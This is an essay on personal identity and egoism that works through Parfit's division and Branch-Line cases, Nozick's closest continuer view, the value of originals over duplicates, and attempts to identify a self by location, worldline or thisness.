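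Williams had already objected that whether I am some future person should depend only on my relation to that person. He also thought that we shouldn't assert one important judgement and deny another unless their grounds differ in an important way. His example was a man who is psychologically continuous with the dead Guy Fawkes. If that continuity makes him Fawkes, a second such man would have an equally good claim, but they can't both be Fawkes. Williams concluded that personal identity requires keeping the same body. Parfit kept the two requirements but applied them to what matters instead of to identity. On his view, a second successor affects whether we can call my relation to the first "identity", but makes little or no difference to how much that relation matters.

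The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that identity depends on what other candidates exist. In his theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's *closest continuer*, as measured along several weighted dimensions. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) explains this with the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace its planks one by one at sea, and somebody on shore builds the old planks into a second ship. The repaired ship has the old structure, and the second ship has the old material. If structure and material carry equal weight, the two ships tie and neither is the original. Nozick thought that people partly set the weights for their own identity, because a self helps to define itself and can change what it counts as important over a lifetime.

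Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends the view as a genuine metaphysical theory that solves a problem no theory could solve by looking only at what is internal to a person. He may be right about identity, since many ordinary facts depend on rivals. A runner can win or lose a race with the same time, depending on who else has entered. But it doesn't follow that an egoist should care only about the closest continuer. If one of two otherwise equal successors keeps a single childhood memory that the other has lost, he is the closest continuer. If the other regains that memory, the first is no longer the closest, although nothing about him or his past has changed.

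David Lewis wanted to avoid choosing between identity and what matters. His solution was that there were two people all along, a view Parfit sets out in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* in order to attack it. Lewis thought of a person as a series of stages. If S is the stage before the operation, and S₁ and S₂ are the two stages after it, then one person, C₁, consists of S and S₁, and another, C₂, consists of S and S₂. They share S, as two roads share a stretch before a fork. We count only one patient before the operation because, for everyday purposes, we don't distinguish people whose stages have been the same so far. The result looks neat because any two stages that stand in relation R are also stages of a common person.

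Parfit replied that it can be the wrong person. C₁'s present stage, S, stands in relation R to S₂. If relation R is what matters in survival, S₂ has what matters for the survival of C₁. But S₂ is a stage of C₂ and never of C₁, so what matters can be present without identity after all. He also found it odd to count the patient as two people on Monday only because of what the surgeons will do on Tuesday, as if East and West Germany had already been two nations before 1945.

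Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that this kind of dependence on outside facts is almost impossible to avoid. He thinks nearly every account of personal identity has it in cases of division, including those of Lewis and Dainton, which people usually recommend as exceptions. Lewis's account is also little practical help to an egoist. C₁ and C₂ share one brain until the operation, so C₁ can't wish for the better hotel room for himself without C₂ wishing for it in the same words, and neither can act without the other.

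### A choice between (10, 0) and (6, 6)

Alternatively, an egoist who accepts relation R can aim at the good of every later person continuous with him as he is now, rather than looking for one successor. He then needs a way to combine their goods.

Parfit found the same problem in punishment. If a criminal divides after being sentenced to twenty years, should each of the two resulting people serve twenty years, or only ten? *Does Division Multiply Desert?* applies the question to a murderer who has truly reformed, so that punishing him would benefit nobody and only desert could justify it. Kent asks whether running the same conscious life *N* times is *N* times as valuable as running it once. The egoist has to decide whether to add up his successors' lives or average them.

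Suppose A will divide tomorrow into B, who gets the left half of the brain, and C, who gets the right. A can arrange for B to have a future worth 10 and C a future worth nothing, or for each of them to have a future worth 6.

| A's rule | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | What A chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the successors' good | 10 | 12 | (6, 6) |
| Average it | 5 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| Count only B | 10 | 6 | (10, 0) |
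| Count only C | 0 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| A tie ends the person | none | none | no ranking |

Adding and averaging agree here because A has two successors either way, and the average is always half the sum. They disagree if A can also refuse the operation and live on undivided with a future worth 8. If he adds, he prefers dividing on either terms, even into two mediocre lives worth 5 each, since 12 and 10 are both more than 8. If he averages, he refuses, since 8 is more than 6 or 5. Parfit's drug comparison suggests adding, because two lots of years that run side by side are still two lots of years. But C's existence doesn't make B's life any better for B, which favours averaging. The concept of continuity doesn't settle whether to add or average, nor does it rule out giving the two successors unequal weights.

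A could also count only B, since he can tell the two apart in advance as the left-hander and the right-hander. Parfit allowed that the original person could plan for one successor to stay in his old career and the other to make a fresh start. But the rule that counts only C has the same form and leads to the opposite choice. If B and C exchange names, (10, 0) becomes (0, 10). The sum and the average stay the same, but the value under the rule that counts only B drops from 10 to 0. B and C stand in the same relation to A, so A would need some other reason to care about the left half of his brain and not the right.

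If a tie ends the person, A has no future of his own to improve, so as an egoist he has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Nozick's theory seems to leave A in this position, because B and C are equally close continuers. But Nozick separated identity from concern. According to Cooper, Nozick thought that someone facing such a tie shouldn't regard it as death. He should look at both branches through what Nozick called "Platonic glasses", as the nearest thing to his own continued existence the world offers, and care about them just as he cares about himself. A then has a reason to prefer one arrangement, and if he cares equally about B and C, he will choose (6, 6), whether he adds or averages.

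Parfit called this wishful thinking. He granted that it might be good for Nozick to see things this way, but compared him to someone who wants to be deceived by Nozick's own "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies any illusion one likes. Cooper replies on Nozick's behalf that a belief can be rational partly because of what it symbolises for the believer, and that the trunk and its branches are alike enough to make this belief credible. A doesn't need that defence. He can admit that he will be neither B nor C and still notice that he has to each of them the relation that made him care about tomorrow.

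However, A's concern should not follow identity whenever it can. If it did, and B turned out to have that one extra childhood memory, B would be A's closest continuer. A would then switch from (6, 6) to (10, 0), leaving C with nothing because of a single memory.

### Whether odd cases matter

The philosopher Mark Johnston thought that Parfit had concluded too much from cases like this. In ordinary life, a person's body, mind and identity continue together, and it is reasonable for her to care about her own future as such. If she were about to divide, it would be unsettled which future was hers, and she might reasonably extend her concern to both successors. But she needn't conclude that identity doesn't matter in ordinary cases, where it is settled. Similarly, a man with one wife can validly leave his house to "my wife", even though the wording would be ambiguous if he had two.

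Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, put a similar reply to their students, asking why a theory that tells us what is rational across realistic life events should also have to cover science fiction, especially if the cases might be impossible. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the division case shows that ordinary prudence rests on a mistake.

Johnston's answer would be weak if it relied only on the fact that everybody has special concern for their own future. Parfit pointed out that animals without this concern would be more likely to die before passing on their genes. People would therefore have the concern whether or not it was justified, so the fact that everybody has it is no evidence that it is justified. He added that the evolutionary explanation doesn't count against the concern either. Johnston needs some further reason to think that ordinary self-concern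 is legitimate, and the egoist can offer Sidgwick's point that one's own existence is distinct from anybody else's.

McFadzean rejects this line of defence. He argues that an agent who gives branching any probability above zero must have values that cover it. That seems too strict a condition for having coherent values, because nobody has worked out what they would want in every possible situation. But it is reasonable to expect it of A, who is having the surgery tomorrow.

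Cases of division may also be less rare than they seem. Jones and Müller (2024) point out in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that on the Everettian, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum theory, physical interactions constantly divide systems, including people, into branches. We wouldn't notice, because each of us sees only one branch. If this is true, a strict clause against branching would imply that hardly anyone survives for long, and Johnston could no longer treat division as an exception. The interpretation is controversial, but it shows that an egoist might have to care about all his successors just to make ordinary plans.

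### A class of successors

McFadzean concludes that causal continuity can define a class, but egoism has to select a unique member of that class. When A branches into B and C and both satisfy the criterion, continuity alone gives no reason to privilege B. He is right, and this defeats a continuity theorist who insists on having one successor, because a rule that counts only B privileges B for no reason that continuity supplies.

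But the claim that egoism needs a unique member is McFadzean's. If A cares about B and C equally, he has no unique member to select, yet he is still heavily biased. He will choose (6, 6) for his own successors even if the same money would bring a stranger a future worth 50. He cares about a class of future people because of their connection to one present person, himself.

McFadzean could answer that A has given up egoism, since B and C are two people and A is neither of them. That is true on a strict reading of "his own good". Parfit offered a looser way of talking, in which B and C are A's "future selves" and A survives as both without being either. Whether A still counts as an egoist in this looser sense is partly a question about the word. Before he heard about the operation, A wanted there to be a life tomorrow that continued from his own, and now there will be two.

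A bigger problem appears when the branches keep dividing. Parfit imagined beings who reproduce by splitting in two. After four rounds of division, one such being has thirty descendants, sixteen of them in the last generation. It is psychologically continuous with all thirty, but it may have no direct psychological links to the last sixteen.

An egoist at the root of this tree has to decide which part of relation R he cares about. If it is continuity, all thirty descendants count equally, including those who have nothing in common with him. If it is connectedness, his concern fades as the links weaken, and the same is true for people who never divide. The thirty-year-old with the pension is less closely connected to himself at seventy than to himself at thirty-one. Parfit agreed that saving for old age is in the young man's self-interest, because self-interest by definition gives equal weight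 to every part of a life. But he argued that it can't be irrational to care less when what matters holds to a lesser degree. A rational egoist can't accept this and remain neutral about time, so he has a reason to prefer continuity.

Continuity can spread too far, however. Parfit also imagined beings who fuse in pairs every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everybody alive at some early date might be an ancestor of everybody alive at a later one. Two of the early beings, each caring about all of his own successors, would then both want the good of everyone in the distant future. Their egoism would still be coherent, but in the long run nobody could tell it from benevolence. Human beings don't fuse, so a human egoist can still tell his own successors from his neighbour's.

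### The root of the tree

Continuity is a relation, so an egoist who says he values the good of all continuers has to say whose continuers he means. If he says "mine, starting from me as I am now", he uses the words he set out to explain. If he says "those of the patient in bed four at noon on Tuesday", he avoids those words, but only by putting his value in the description form.

The traveller's chance duplicate on the distant planet happens to have the traveller's values too, word for word. If the traveller's value is in the description form, which names the traveller as the root, the duplicate will want to provide for the traveller's successors and will neglect his own old age. If it is in the pronoun form, which uses the word "my", the duplicate will look after himself. Only someone with the pronoun form is an egoist in the ordinary sense.

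An additive egoist values the centred world ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ at the total good, in *w* from *t* onwards, of everyone who is continuous with *i* as *i* is at *t*. Continuity explains how concern spreads from *i* to later people, but not why *i* should be this person rather than his neighbour, who has branching futures of his own. The theory therefore reduces "Which of those people will be me?" to "Which of these people am I now?", which it doesn't answer.

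Nozick's theory also relies on an indexical. Cooper reports that Nozick explained "I" using the phrase "this very reflexive self-referrer", which begins with the indexical "this". McFadzean would count this as another dependence on a label, though the centred account already accommodates it.

The root also changes over time. On Tuesday, A uses "my good" to cover the futures of both B and C. By Wednesday there are two roots, and when B says "my good", he leaves out C. Jones and Müller use a world of dividing people to argue that "my" can be ambiguous, and suggest that its inhabitants might learn to specify a place and time when referring to a person. A would then have signed the form for (6, 6) on behalf of Tuesday's patient. B, who wakes up with a future worth 6 when he could have had 10, may wish that A had chosen differently.

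## Being the original

When surgeons divide one brain between two bodies, neither of the people who wake up has a better claim to be the patient. When a machine copies a man, one of the two resulting people usually does have a better claim, because he still has the body that was scanned and the other has just been built. An egoist can therefore say that his final aim is the good of the original, because the original has a status that no copy can have, however exact.

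He has a reasonable case. The original married his wife and signed his mortgage, while the copy only seems to remember doing so. No improvement in the machine could change this, because a copy made at noon can't have done anything at eleven. Being the original also seems to pick out exactly one person, which causal continuity failed to do.

### The Branch-Line case

In a story in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit has been travelling by teletransporter for several years. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. He learns that the New Scanner records his blueprint without destroying his brain and body, and that if he stays for an hour, he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a man in a white coat tells him privately that the New Scanner seems to be damaging people's hearts. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he must expect cardiac failure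 within a few days.

The replica appears on the screen and tries to console Parfit with the thoughts that Parfit had recently offered to a dying friend, but they are not very consoling. The replica also promises that he and Parfit's wife will look after the children, and that he will finish Parfit's book. He can do this as well as Parfit could, since he has all the drafts and intentions. The replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. He will also feel nothing when Parfit's heart stops, and he will live another forty years.

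Anyone who privileges the original can simply say that the man who matters is dying and a man very like him is not. Parfit agrees that it is natural to call them two people. But he concludes that the dying man's relation to his replica contains almost everything that matters in ordinary survival. He uses two analogies to make this conclusion easier to accept.

The replica is continuous with the man who pressed the button that morning, but not with the man who has since heard the bad news. Parfit compares this to taking certain sleeping pills. Someone who takes one stays awake for an hour but remembers nothing of the second half-hour the next day. If he solves a practical problem in that half-hour, he has to write himself a letter about it, as he would to another person. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found such a letter under his razor.

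The two lives also overlap, and neither man is aware of what the other is thinking. Parfit compares this to the exam in which he divides his mind. He doesn't extend the argument to long overlaps. If the replica had already been living his own life for forty years, the dying man's prospect would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. Before the traveller presses the button, he can look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the other man's life, which Parfit grants would be difficult.

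### Why many readers resist

Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, expected most people to think that the man on Earth faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death, though his replica would be some consolation. He attributed this view to their belief in a further fact about personal identity. He argued that if there is no such fact, ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, and the dying man loses nothing he ever had.

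But a reader can reject the analogy with the sleeping pill without believing in a further fact. The man who takes the pill loses some memories, but his capacity for experience lasts through the night. On Barry Dainton's view, that capacity keeps a person in existence, and the man on Earth will lose it within days.

Parfit also relies on the principle that only the effect matters, not its cause. If artificial eyes gave a blind woman ordinary visual experience, she would have no reason to mind its unusual cause, and he thinks the same is true of a replica's memories. The lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare replies that this comparison invites agreement without arguing for it, because causes sometimes matter a great deal. For example, we care whether a friend says something kind out of love or to avoid hurting our feelings.

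In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Read (2015) objects to both the method and the moral of the thought experiment. He contrasts it with *The Prestige*, Christopher Priest's novel and the Nolan brothers' film of it, about a stage magician with a machine that duplicates him. In the film, one of the two men drowns in a tank under the stage while the other takes the applause. It is hard to watch this and think that the drowning man loses little because the other survives.

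Parfit himself thought it might not be irrational to mildly prefer keeping one's present brain and body, as people want to keep the wedding ring from their ceremony rather than an exactly similar one. He thought a strong preference would be irrational. An egoist who cares only about the original has a much stronger preference, so he needs a better reason for it than people have for keeping their rings.

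### Origins that could not have been different

The American philosopher Saul Kripke seems to offer one. In *Naming and Necessity*, he argued that a thing could not have had a different origin. *On the Non-Necessity of Origin*, a paper that disputes this thesis, explains that it requires a human being to have come from the two people who in fact supplied the sperm and the egg, and an inanimate object to have come from the hunk of matter it in fact came from. A carpenter who had used another piece of wood would have made a different table, even if it looked similar.

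The thesis is about how history might have gone differently. Immanuel Kant might have died in his cradle, so writing the *Critique of Pure Reason* can't be essential to being Kant. Parfit imagines that Kant's mother conceived a child a month later than she did, and that by coincidence this child had all of Kant's genes and went on to write the same books. On the origin view, the child would not have been Kant, because he would have grown from a different pair of cells.

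Others think a person could have had different parents. Someone at one of Kant's lectures in 1780 might have pointed at him and said that *this* man could have had different parents, provided that his different life had still led him to be standing there, looking just like that. Parfit describes this view too and doesn't decide between the two.

Even if Kripke is right that a person's origin is essential to him, this doesn't show that the man on Mars is a different person from the traveller. An egoist might argue that it does, because the man on Mars began this morning in the Replicator. But that assumes the traveller died. If he survived teletransportation, the man on Mars began as a baby in a hospital and has since changed bodies. People who disagree about whether the traveller survived can all accept Kripke's thesis, so they will have to settle their disagreement in some other way.

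The thesis also gives only a necessary condition for being a particular person, and the egoist needs a sufficient one. Identical twins grow from the same fertilised egg. Parfit points out that any fertilised egg might have split, so a person's origin can't be fully distinctive of him. An egoist who valued whoever had his origin would have to value his identical twin as he values himself. He would have the same problem after a symmetrical division, because each resulting person would have half of a brain that grew from one egg.

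People don't seem to treat a shared origin as what matters in those they love, either. If a man has loved Mary Smith for years and she dies, her identical twin can't simply take her place. Parfit thinks that her replica could, because it would seem to remember their life together, even though it is the twin who shares Mary's origin. Bernard Williams was much less happy about replicas. He imagined a world with many Mary Smiths, in which a lover might visit a run-down one nearby, as people go to a poor provincial performance of *Figaro* rather than hear no *Figaro* at all. But Williams wanted to protect love for a person with a particular body, and Mary's twin doesn't have her body.

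### Blankets, goblets and paintings

The preference for originals begins early. In Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), young children watched a conjuring trick in which a machine seemed to make exact copies of objects. In the first study, they were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to, such as a blanket, than a copy of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the thing they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

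In the second study, the experimenters put a metal goblet in the machine and told children of about six that it was special, either because it had once belonged to the Queen or because it was made of a precious metal. The children often valued the Queen's goblet more than an identical copy. They showed no such preference when the goblet was special because of its metal.

Adults do something similar with art. In five experiments, Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) gave people hypothetical stories in which someone duplicated an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. The results suggested that people value original artworks more than duplicates because the original is a unique creative act and because it had physical contact with the artist, which psychologists call contagion.

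Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes later work by George Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith that is closer to the egoist's problem, because it asked whether a duplicate continues the original. They told 37 undergraduates about a student who makes either an artwork or a tool. Somebody then makes an exact duplicate, and the original is destroyed. The undergraduates were less likely to think the duplicate continued the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, but more likely if the artist had made the duplicate himself. A second study gave 303 adults stories about a painting called "Dawn". One participant in the research said a duplicate was not the original that the artist had "poured his heart and soul into". Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* reports the researchers' conclusion that people think about artworks more as they think about people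 than as they think about other objects.

The strength of the preference varies by country. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* reports an experiment in which 315 Americans and 294 Indians estimated the value of originals and duplicates. The researchers priced every original at $10,000, but the difference in estimated value between original and duplicate still varied with the respondent's country for a painting and for a sweater that had belonged to the respondent's favourite living celebrity.

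These experiments show that people prefer originals, but not that they are right to. Newman stresses that his results are about what people think makes originals valuable, not what does, as Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* reports. Philosophers disagree about whether the preference is justified. Gregory Currie, whose view *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* summarises, holds that two paintings differ aesthetically only if somebody could perceive a difference between them. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that caring about an artist's touch is not clearly irrational, even if it is rooted in magical thinking.

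Even if the preference is reasonable, it doesn't help the egoist much. A blanket is precious to a child because of its history with her, and the goblet was precious because of its history with the Queen. The children had no preference for the original when only the metal made an object special, so being first was not enough by itself. An original person would also need a history with someone who already matters. He may have one, since he is the man his wife married. She has a good reason to want him and not the copy, but that reason is hers. If the egoist says he matters because of his long history with himself, he hasn't explained why that self matters more than anyone else.

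### Who came first

McFadzean objects on different grounds, calling the privilege of the original "a coordinate choice over histories". He argues that in realistic models that include simulations, resets and parallel instances, two histories can yield the same predictions but differ on which instance came first, depending on how finely events are divided and where the boundaries of an instance are drawn. An egoist who values the first instance would then value equivalent histories differently, which violates representation invariance.

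The Branch-Line case is different. The man on Earth has a body with decades of medical records, the scanner presumably keeps a log, and the message took three minutes to reach Mars. Even in relativity theory, if a signal travels from one event to another, all observers agree about which happened first, however they are moving, so the order of these events doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. "Has a body that existed before the scan" is therefore a predicate without indexicals that is true of only one of the two men. McFadzean's theorem is about individuals who share every such predicate, so it doesn't apply to these two.

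His objection is better when no signal connects the candidates. In another of Parfit's stories, the scanner destroys the traveller and sends his blueprint both to Mars and to Io, a moon of Jupiter. Light takes about half an hour to get from Mars to Io even when the planets are closest. If the two replicas wake up within ten minutes of each other, observers who are moving fast enough in different directions will disagree about which woke first, and none of them will be mistaken. "The first replica" then really does depend on a choice of coordinates. (An egoist could also say that the original died in the scanner and that neither replica counts.)

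Resets also make it unclear what counts as the original. Suppose a technician saves the state of a program on Monday, lets it run until Wednesday and then restores Monday's version. She has ended the original if it was the running process, but resumed it if it was the saved state. She could read the whole log and still have to decide which to call the original. Parfit gives the example of a club that stops meeting, after which some people start a club with the same name and rules. Whether it is the same club is an empty question, because everyone already knows what happened. In a simulation, even the order of instances can be ambiguous, because a computer may calculate a later year before an earlier one. One instance could then be first by the computer's clock and another by the simulated calendar.

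These cases limit the criterion but don't refute it. If the machines that copy an egoist have reliable clocks, he can still say which man is the original.

### The copy who knows he is a copy

A copy can also read the record, which is a problem for the egoist. In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, Kent (2023) imagines a machine that scans a man called Bob and builds a replica. He calls the scanned man Bob0 and the replica Bob1. Physical laws may not allow such a copy, but Kent assumes for the sake of argument that both men are conscious and that each is equally convinced he is the person who lived Bob's earlier life. They are in different places from the start, and their experiences soon differ too.

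Suppose Bob was an egoist who valued the original, and there is now only one dose of a medicine that both men need. Bob1 knows from the log that he is the copy. What he should do depends on which value he inherited.

| What each man values | Who should get the medicine, according to Bob0 | Who should get the medicine, according to Bob1 |
|---|---|---|
| The good of the original | Bob0 | Bob0 |
| The good of everyone whose memories go back to Bob's childhood | Either | Either |
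| The good of the person with *my* origin, counting from when my body began | Bob0 | Bob1 |

If Bob put his value in the description form, as the good of the original, Bob1 has to give up the medicine. The two men will agree about this, and their values are coherent. But Bob1 is not an egoist, because he is serving another man's good instead of his own.

If Bob1 values the good of the person with his own origin, he has to decide what that origin is. He might trace it to the childhood he seems to remember, but Bob0 remembers the same childhood, so this doesn't single out either of them. He might instead trace it to the machine that built him an hour ago, in which case he keeps the medicine. He is then an egoist again, even though he isn't the original of anyone, but only because what he values again depends on the pronoun "my".

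A copy behaves this way in a version of Parfit's Branch-Line case. Parfit, the man on Earth, has committed a crime, and the police catch his replica, Backup. The judge gives Backup a life sentence because he has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he did not choose to resemble Parfit and can't deserve punishment for what Parfit did before Backup existed.

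Parfit expected most people to side with Backup, and if they are right, being the original matters for some purposes. Only the original is guilty of the crime, and perhaps only he owes the mortgage. But Backup knows that he is a copy and appeals to that fact to stay out of prison. Learning that he was not the original has not made him care less about his own future.

An egoist could answer that Backup is confused, and that only originals have reason to pursue their own good. That answer would be hard to live by in a community that Thomas Nagel invented and Parfit describes. Everyone there over thirty enters a Scanning Replicator once a year, which destroys the person's body and produces a replica that has not aged. If only originals counted, a woman who had lived there for fifty years would have no good of her own to pursue, even in going to the dentist, because the machine destroyed the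 original's body two decades earlier.

The man with the failing heart could also turn out to be the copy. Suppose the attendant reveals that the two men were mixed up. The healthy man is the original and will live for another forty years, while the man with the failing heart came out of the machine that morning. If the copy's final aim were the good of the original, he should be delighted by this news, but he would probably still want treatment for his own heart.

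## Location in space and time

Nobody has to read the scanner's log to see that the man with the failing heart and the healthy man are in different places. Two bodies can't fill the same space at the same moment, so position separates duplicates even if they match down to the last atom. An egoist might therefore hope to say who he is by saying where he is, and he could do so in three ways:

- He could give a coordinate, such as "the person two kilometres east of zero".
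- He could name an object and say how near he is to it, as in "the person closest to the Eiffel Tower".
- He could give his whole path through spacetime, the four-dimensional map on which physicists plot every place and time together. They call such a path a worldline.

Position can distinguish two people, but an egoist also needs it to give him a reason to favour one of them. Suppose the traveller, still on Earth, decides to buy the hotel room for whichever man on Mars will be closer to him. If the two booths stand side by side from east to west, the rotation of Mars will bring one nearer to Earth in the morning and the other in the evening, so he would have to change his booking according to the time of day.

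### Coordinates and distances

McFadzean thinks location is the easiest of the five candidates to refute, because the objection to it doesn't require a duplicate. He argues that an agent who gives final value to what happens near one place has made his values depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinate origin.

This is right about bare coordinates. Suppose Ann, Bob and the Eiffel Tower are on one straight road, and a surveyor measures their positions in kilometres east of a railway station. She then measures them again from a point ten kilometres east of the station.

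| Where zero is | Ann | Bob | Tower | Nearest to zero | Nearest to the tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the station | 2 | 9 | 3 | Ann | Ann |
| Ten kilometres further east | −8 | −1 | −7 | Bob | Ann |

Someone who wanted to benefit whoever is nearest to zero would switch from Ann to Bob, although nobody on the road has moved. Someone who wanted to benefit whoever is nearest to the tower would go on favouring Ann. Moving the origin by *c* subtracts *c* from every position, and (*x* − *c*) − (*y* − *c*) = *x* − *y*, so the distances stay the same. (Observers who move relative to one another can disagree about distances, but relativity supplies a combination of distance and time, the interval, on which they all agree.)

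McFadzean's objection therefore applies only to someone who cares about the zero point. Even the coordinates we use in daily life are mostly distances or angles from something. A ship's longitude is its angle from a line through Greenwich, in London, so a person who favoured sailors at low longitudes would be favouring those near that line. This would be an odd preference, but he wouldn't have to revise it if a new map put zero somewhere else.

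"Near me", like "near the Eiffel Tower", doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because moving the origin changes no distances. But "near me" contains an indexical, so it refers to one place when Ann uses it and to another when Bob does.

An egoist can't get what he wants from either phrase, however. If he values the good of whoever is near the Eiffel Tower and then moves to Lyon, he should go on promoting the good of the people near the tower, even when this is bad for him. He could be more exact and value the good of the person who stood closest to the tower at noon on a certain day. Even if he was that person, anybody else who adopted the same value would have to serve him too. And if he had misread his watch and someone else was closest at noon, he would spend his life serving that person instead.

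An egoist who says he values what is near him is relying on the word he wanted to explain, "him", and misdescribing his own concern. The attendant who straps him into the teletransporter is much nearer to him than the man who will wake up on Mars, but if he thinks he will survive the journey, he doesn't care more about the attendant than about that man.

### A whole path

A worldline looks more promising, because it follows a person as he moves. *Perspectival Uniqueness, the Individuation of Consciousness*, an openly speculative paper in the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy*, uses worldlines to explain why each stream of experience belongs to only one subject. It distinguishes statistical uniqueness from guaranteed uniqueness. A fingerprint match is very unlikely but possible, whereas the system that issues vehicle identification numbers doesn't allow a number to be used twice. Brains are unique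 only statistically, so two could in principle be identical. No two complete physical histories can coincide, so the paper ties each first-person perspective to a history, with the brain supplying the perspective's contents.

The paper also proposes that the hindbrain, which helps to coordinate and time the brain's activity, keeps a perspective steady. It therefore predicts that the loss and recovery of sentience will follow changes in the hindbrain more closely than changes in the cortex. But even if experiments confirmed this, they wouldn't show that a perspective belongs to a worldline, because someone who thinks that brains produce perspectives could accept the same result and conclude that the hindbrain is mainly responsible for producing them.

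An egoist who identified himself with the worldline of his body would at least have clear answers in some of Parfit's cases. The teletransporter ends that worldline on Earth, so he shouldn't press the button. In the Branch-Line case he is the man with the failing heart, and the replica is somebody else.

The egoist has more trouble with division. If two people each wake up with half the patient's brain, both have paths through space and time that lead back through the operation to the patient's birth. According to the paper, once a history splits there are two perspectives, each with its own continuation. That distinguishes the two people from each other, but the patient filling in the form before the operation is on the part both paths share, so his location doesn't single out either person as his future self.

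Even without surgery, it is hard to say which particles make up the egoist's path, because a human body is a huge collection of particles that join and leave it, each with its own worldline. The obvious method, tracing how each stage of the body gives rise to the next, is causal continuity again. He also cannot specify the whole path in advance, because it depends on what he decides to do. If he valued the good of whoever follows a path that turns left at the next corner, and then turned right, he would no longer be looking after himself.

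Everything else has a worldline too, including Bob and his teapot. No two worldlines can coincide, but that gives the egoist no reason to prefer one over another. The paper nearly concedes this when it suggests that there may be no deeper explanation of why a perspective is mine than that it occurs.

### Two iron spheres

On the road to the Eiffel Tower, some description of position is always true of one person and false of the other. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) describes a universe where this is not so. It contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. Black was attacking the principle, which philosophers associate with Leibniz, that no two things can have all their properties in common. The article is a dialogue in which speaker A defends the principle and speaker B attacks it.

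A tries several ways of telling the spheres apart. He says that each is at some distance from the other but at no distance from itself. B agrees, but points out that this is true of both. A then says that the spheres are in different places. B replies that, in this universe, the only reason to call the places different is that different things occupy them, so we would first have to distinguish the spheres in some other way.

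When A wants to name one of the two spheres "*a*", B asks which one he means. The description "the one that a visitor would mark first" doesn't single out either sphere, because no visitor has marked one. B agrees that a real visitor could see one sphere on his left and the other on his right. But the visitor would be a third object, and the spheres would have new relations to him, so the universe would have changed.

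B also argues that we can know there are two things without being able to distinguish them. Two magnetic poles very close together produce a characteristic field, which shows that there are two poles even if nobody can examine either on its own. A is still unconvinced when the dialogue ends.

B also suggests a fuller universe, in which everything on one side of a plane has a double on the other, so that Napoleon surrenders in two places at once. A objects that one of the Napoleons would have his heart on the wrong side. B then replaces the plane with a central point, believing this would put both hearts on the same side. He is mistaken, because reflection through a point also exchanges left and right. He could have used a central line instead, because if everything had a double half a turn away around that line, both hearts would be on the left.

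If one of these Napoleons were an egoist, he could not state his value in the description form, because any description of his distance from Waterloo, the central line or the other Napoleon would also be true of his double. He could still use "I" to refer to himself and act for his own benefit. So "my good" could refer to the good of someone whom no general description picks out.

As far as anybody knows, our universe isn't symmetrical like the one in Black's example. The men in the left and right booths on Mars stand in different relations to the door, the corridor and the nearest volcano. Black's example shows that position doesn't always have to provide a distinguishing description, but it doesn't show that position fails to provide one for us.

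### Which thing is which

Some philosophers try to save the principle by counting "being that very object" as a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Identity of Indiscernibles* describes this response to a universe of three identical spheres, A, B and C, each two units from the others. No ordinary property distinguishes A from B and C, but only A has the property of being A. The speaker in Black's dialogue had already called such a statement a useless tautology, since it amounts only to "A is A".

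Adams thinks these properties matter even so. He calls the property of being a particular individual a *thisness*, and a purely general property a *suchness*. Owning a home is a suchness, but owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, isn't, because it involves one particular house, even if several people have owned it in turn. By this standard, "near an iron tower" is a suchness and "near the Eiffel Tower" isn't. A value that mentions the Eiffel Tower contains no indexicals, but it still depends on one particular thing, and McFadzean might object to privileging one tower as much as to privileging "me".

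Unlike Black's spheres, Adams's two globes, Castor and Pollux, have inhabitants. Adams used them to argue that facts about which thing is which don't follow from facts about what things are like. The philosopher Ian Hacking explained such cases differently. If space were curved tightly enough, a traveller could leave a globe, go straight ahead for two diameters and arrive at the same globe. Hacking thought that "two globes in ordinary space" and "one globe in curved space" could describe the same possible reality, with no fact about which description was right. Adams replied that a reality with two globes very plausibly differs from a reality with one, just because the number of globes differs.

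Adams had another argument, which doesn't rely on geometry. Suppose he has a twin somewhere whose life is almost exactly like his. The only difference is that one night, when both are 27, a dragon with ten horns chases Adams in a nightmare, while the dragon in his twin's nightmare has seven. Since they differ, they are two people. But they were already two people at 22, before anything had happened to distinguish them. Whether they were two people then can't depend on a dream five years later, so they would still have been two if both dragons had had seven horns. In that case, nothing general would ever have distinguished them.

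This argument is persuasive about people, because it is hard to believe that a dream could determine how many of them there had been all along. It rests on the intuition that Adams himself could have had the other dream, and someone who thinks a general description leaves nothing out will reject that intuition. Adams didn't claim that such twins exist. He also thought that a thing's thisness limits what it can be like, so Jimmy Carter, being a person, could not have been a musical performance. He called his position "Moderate Haecceitism", from the medieval term for thisness.

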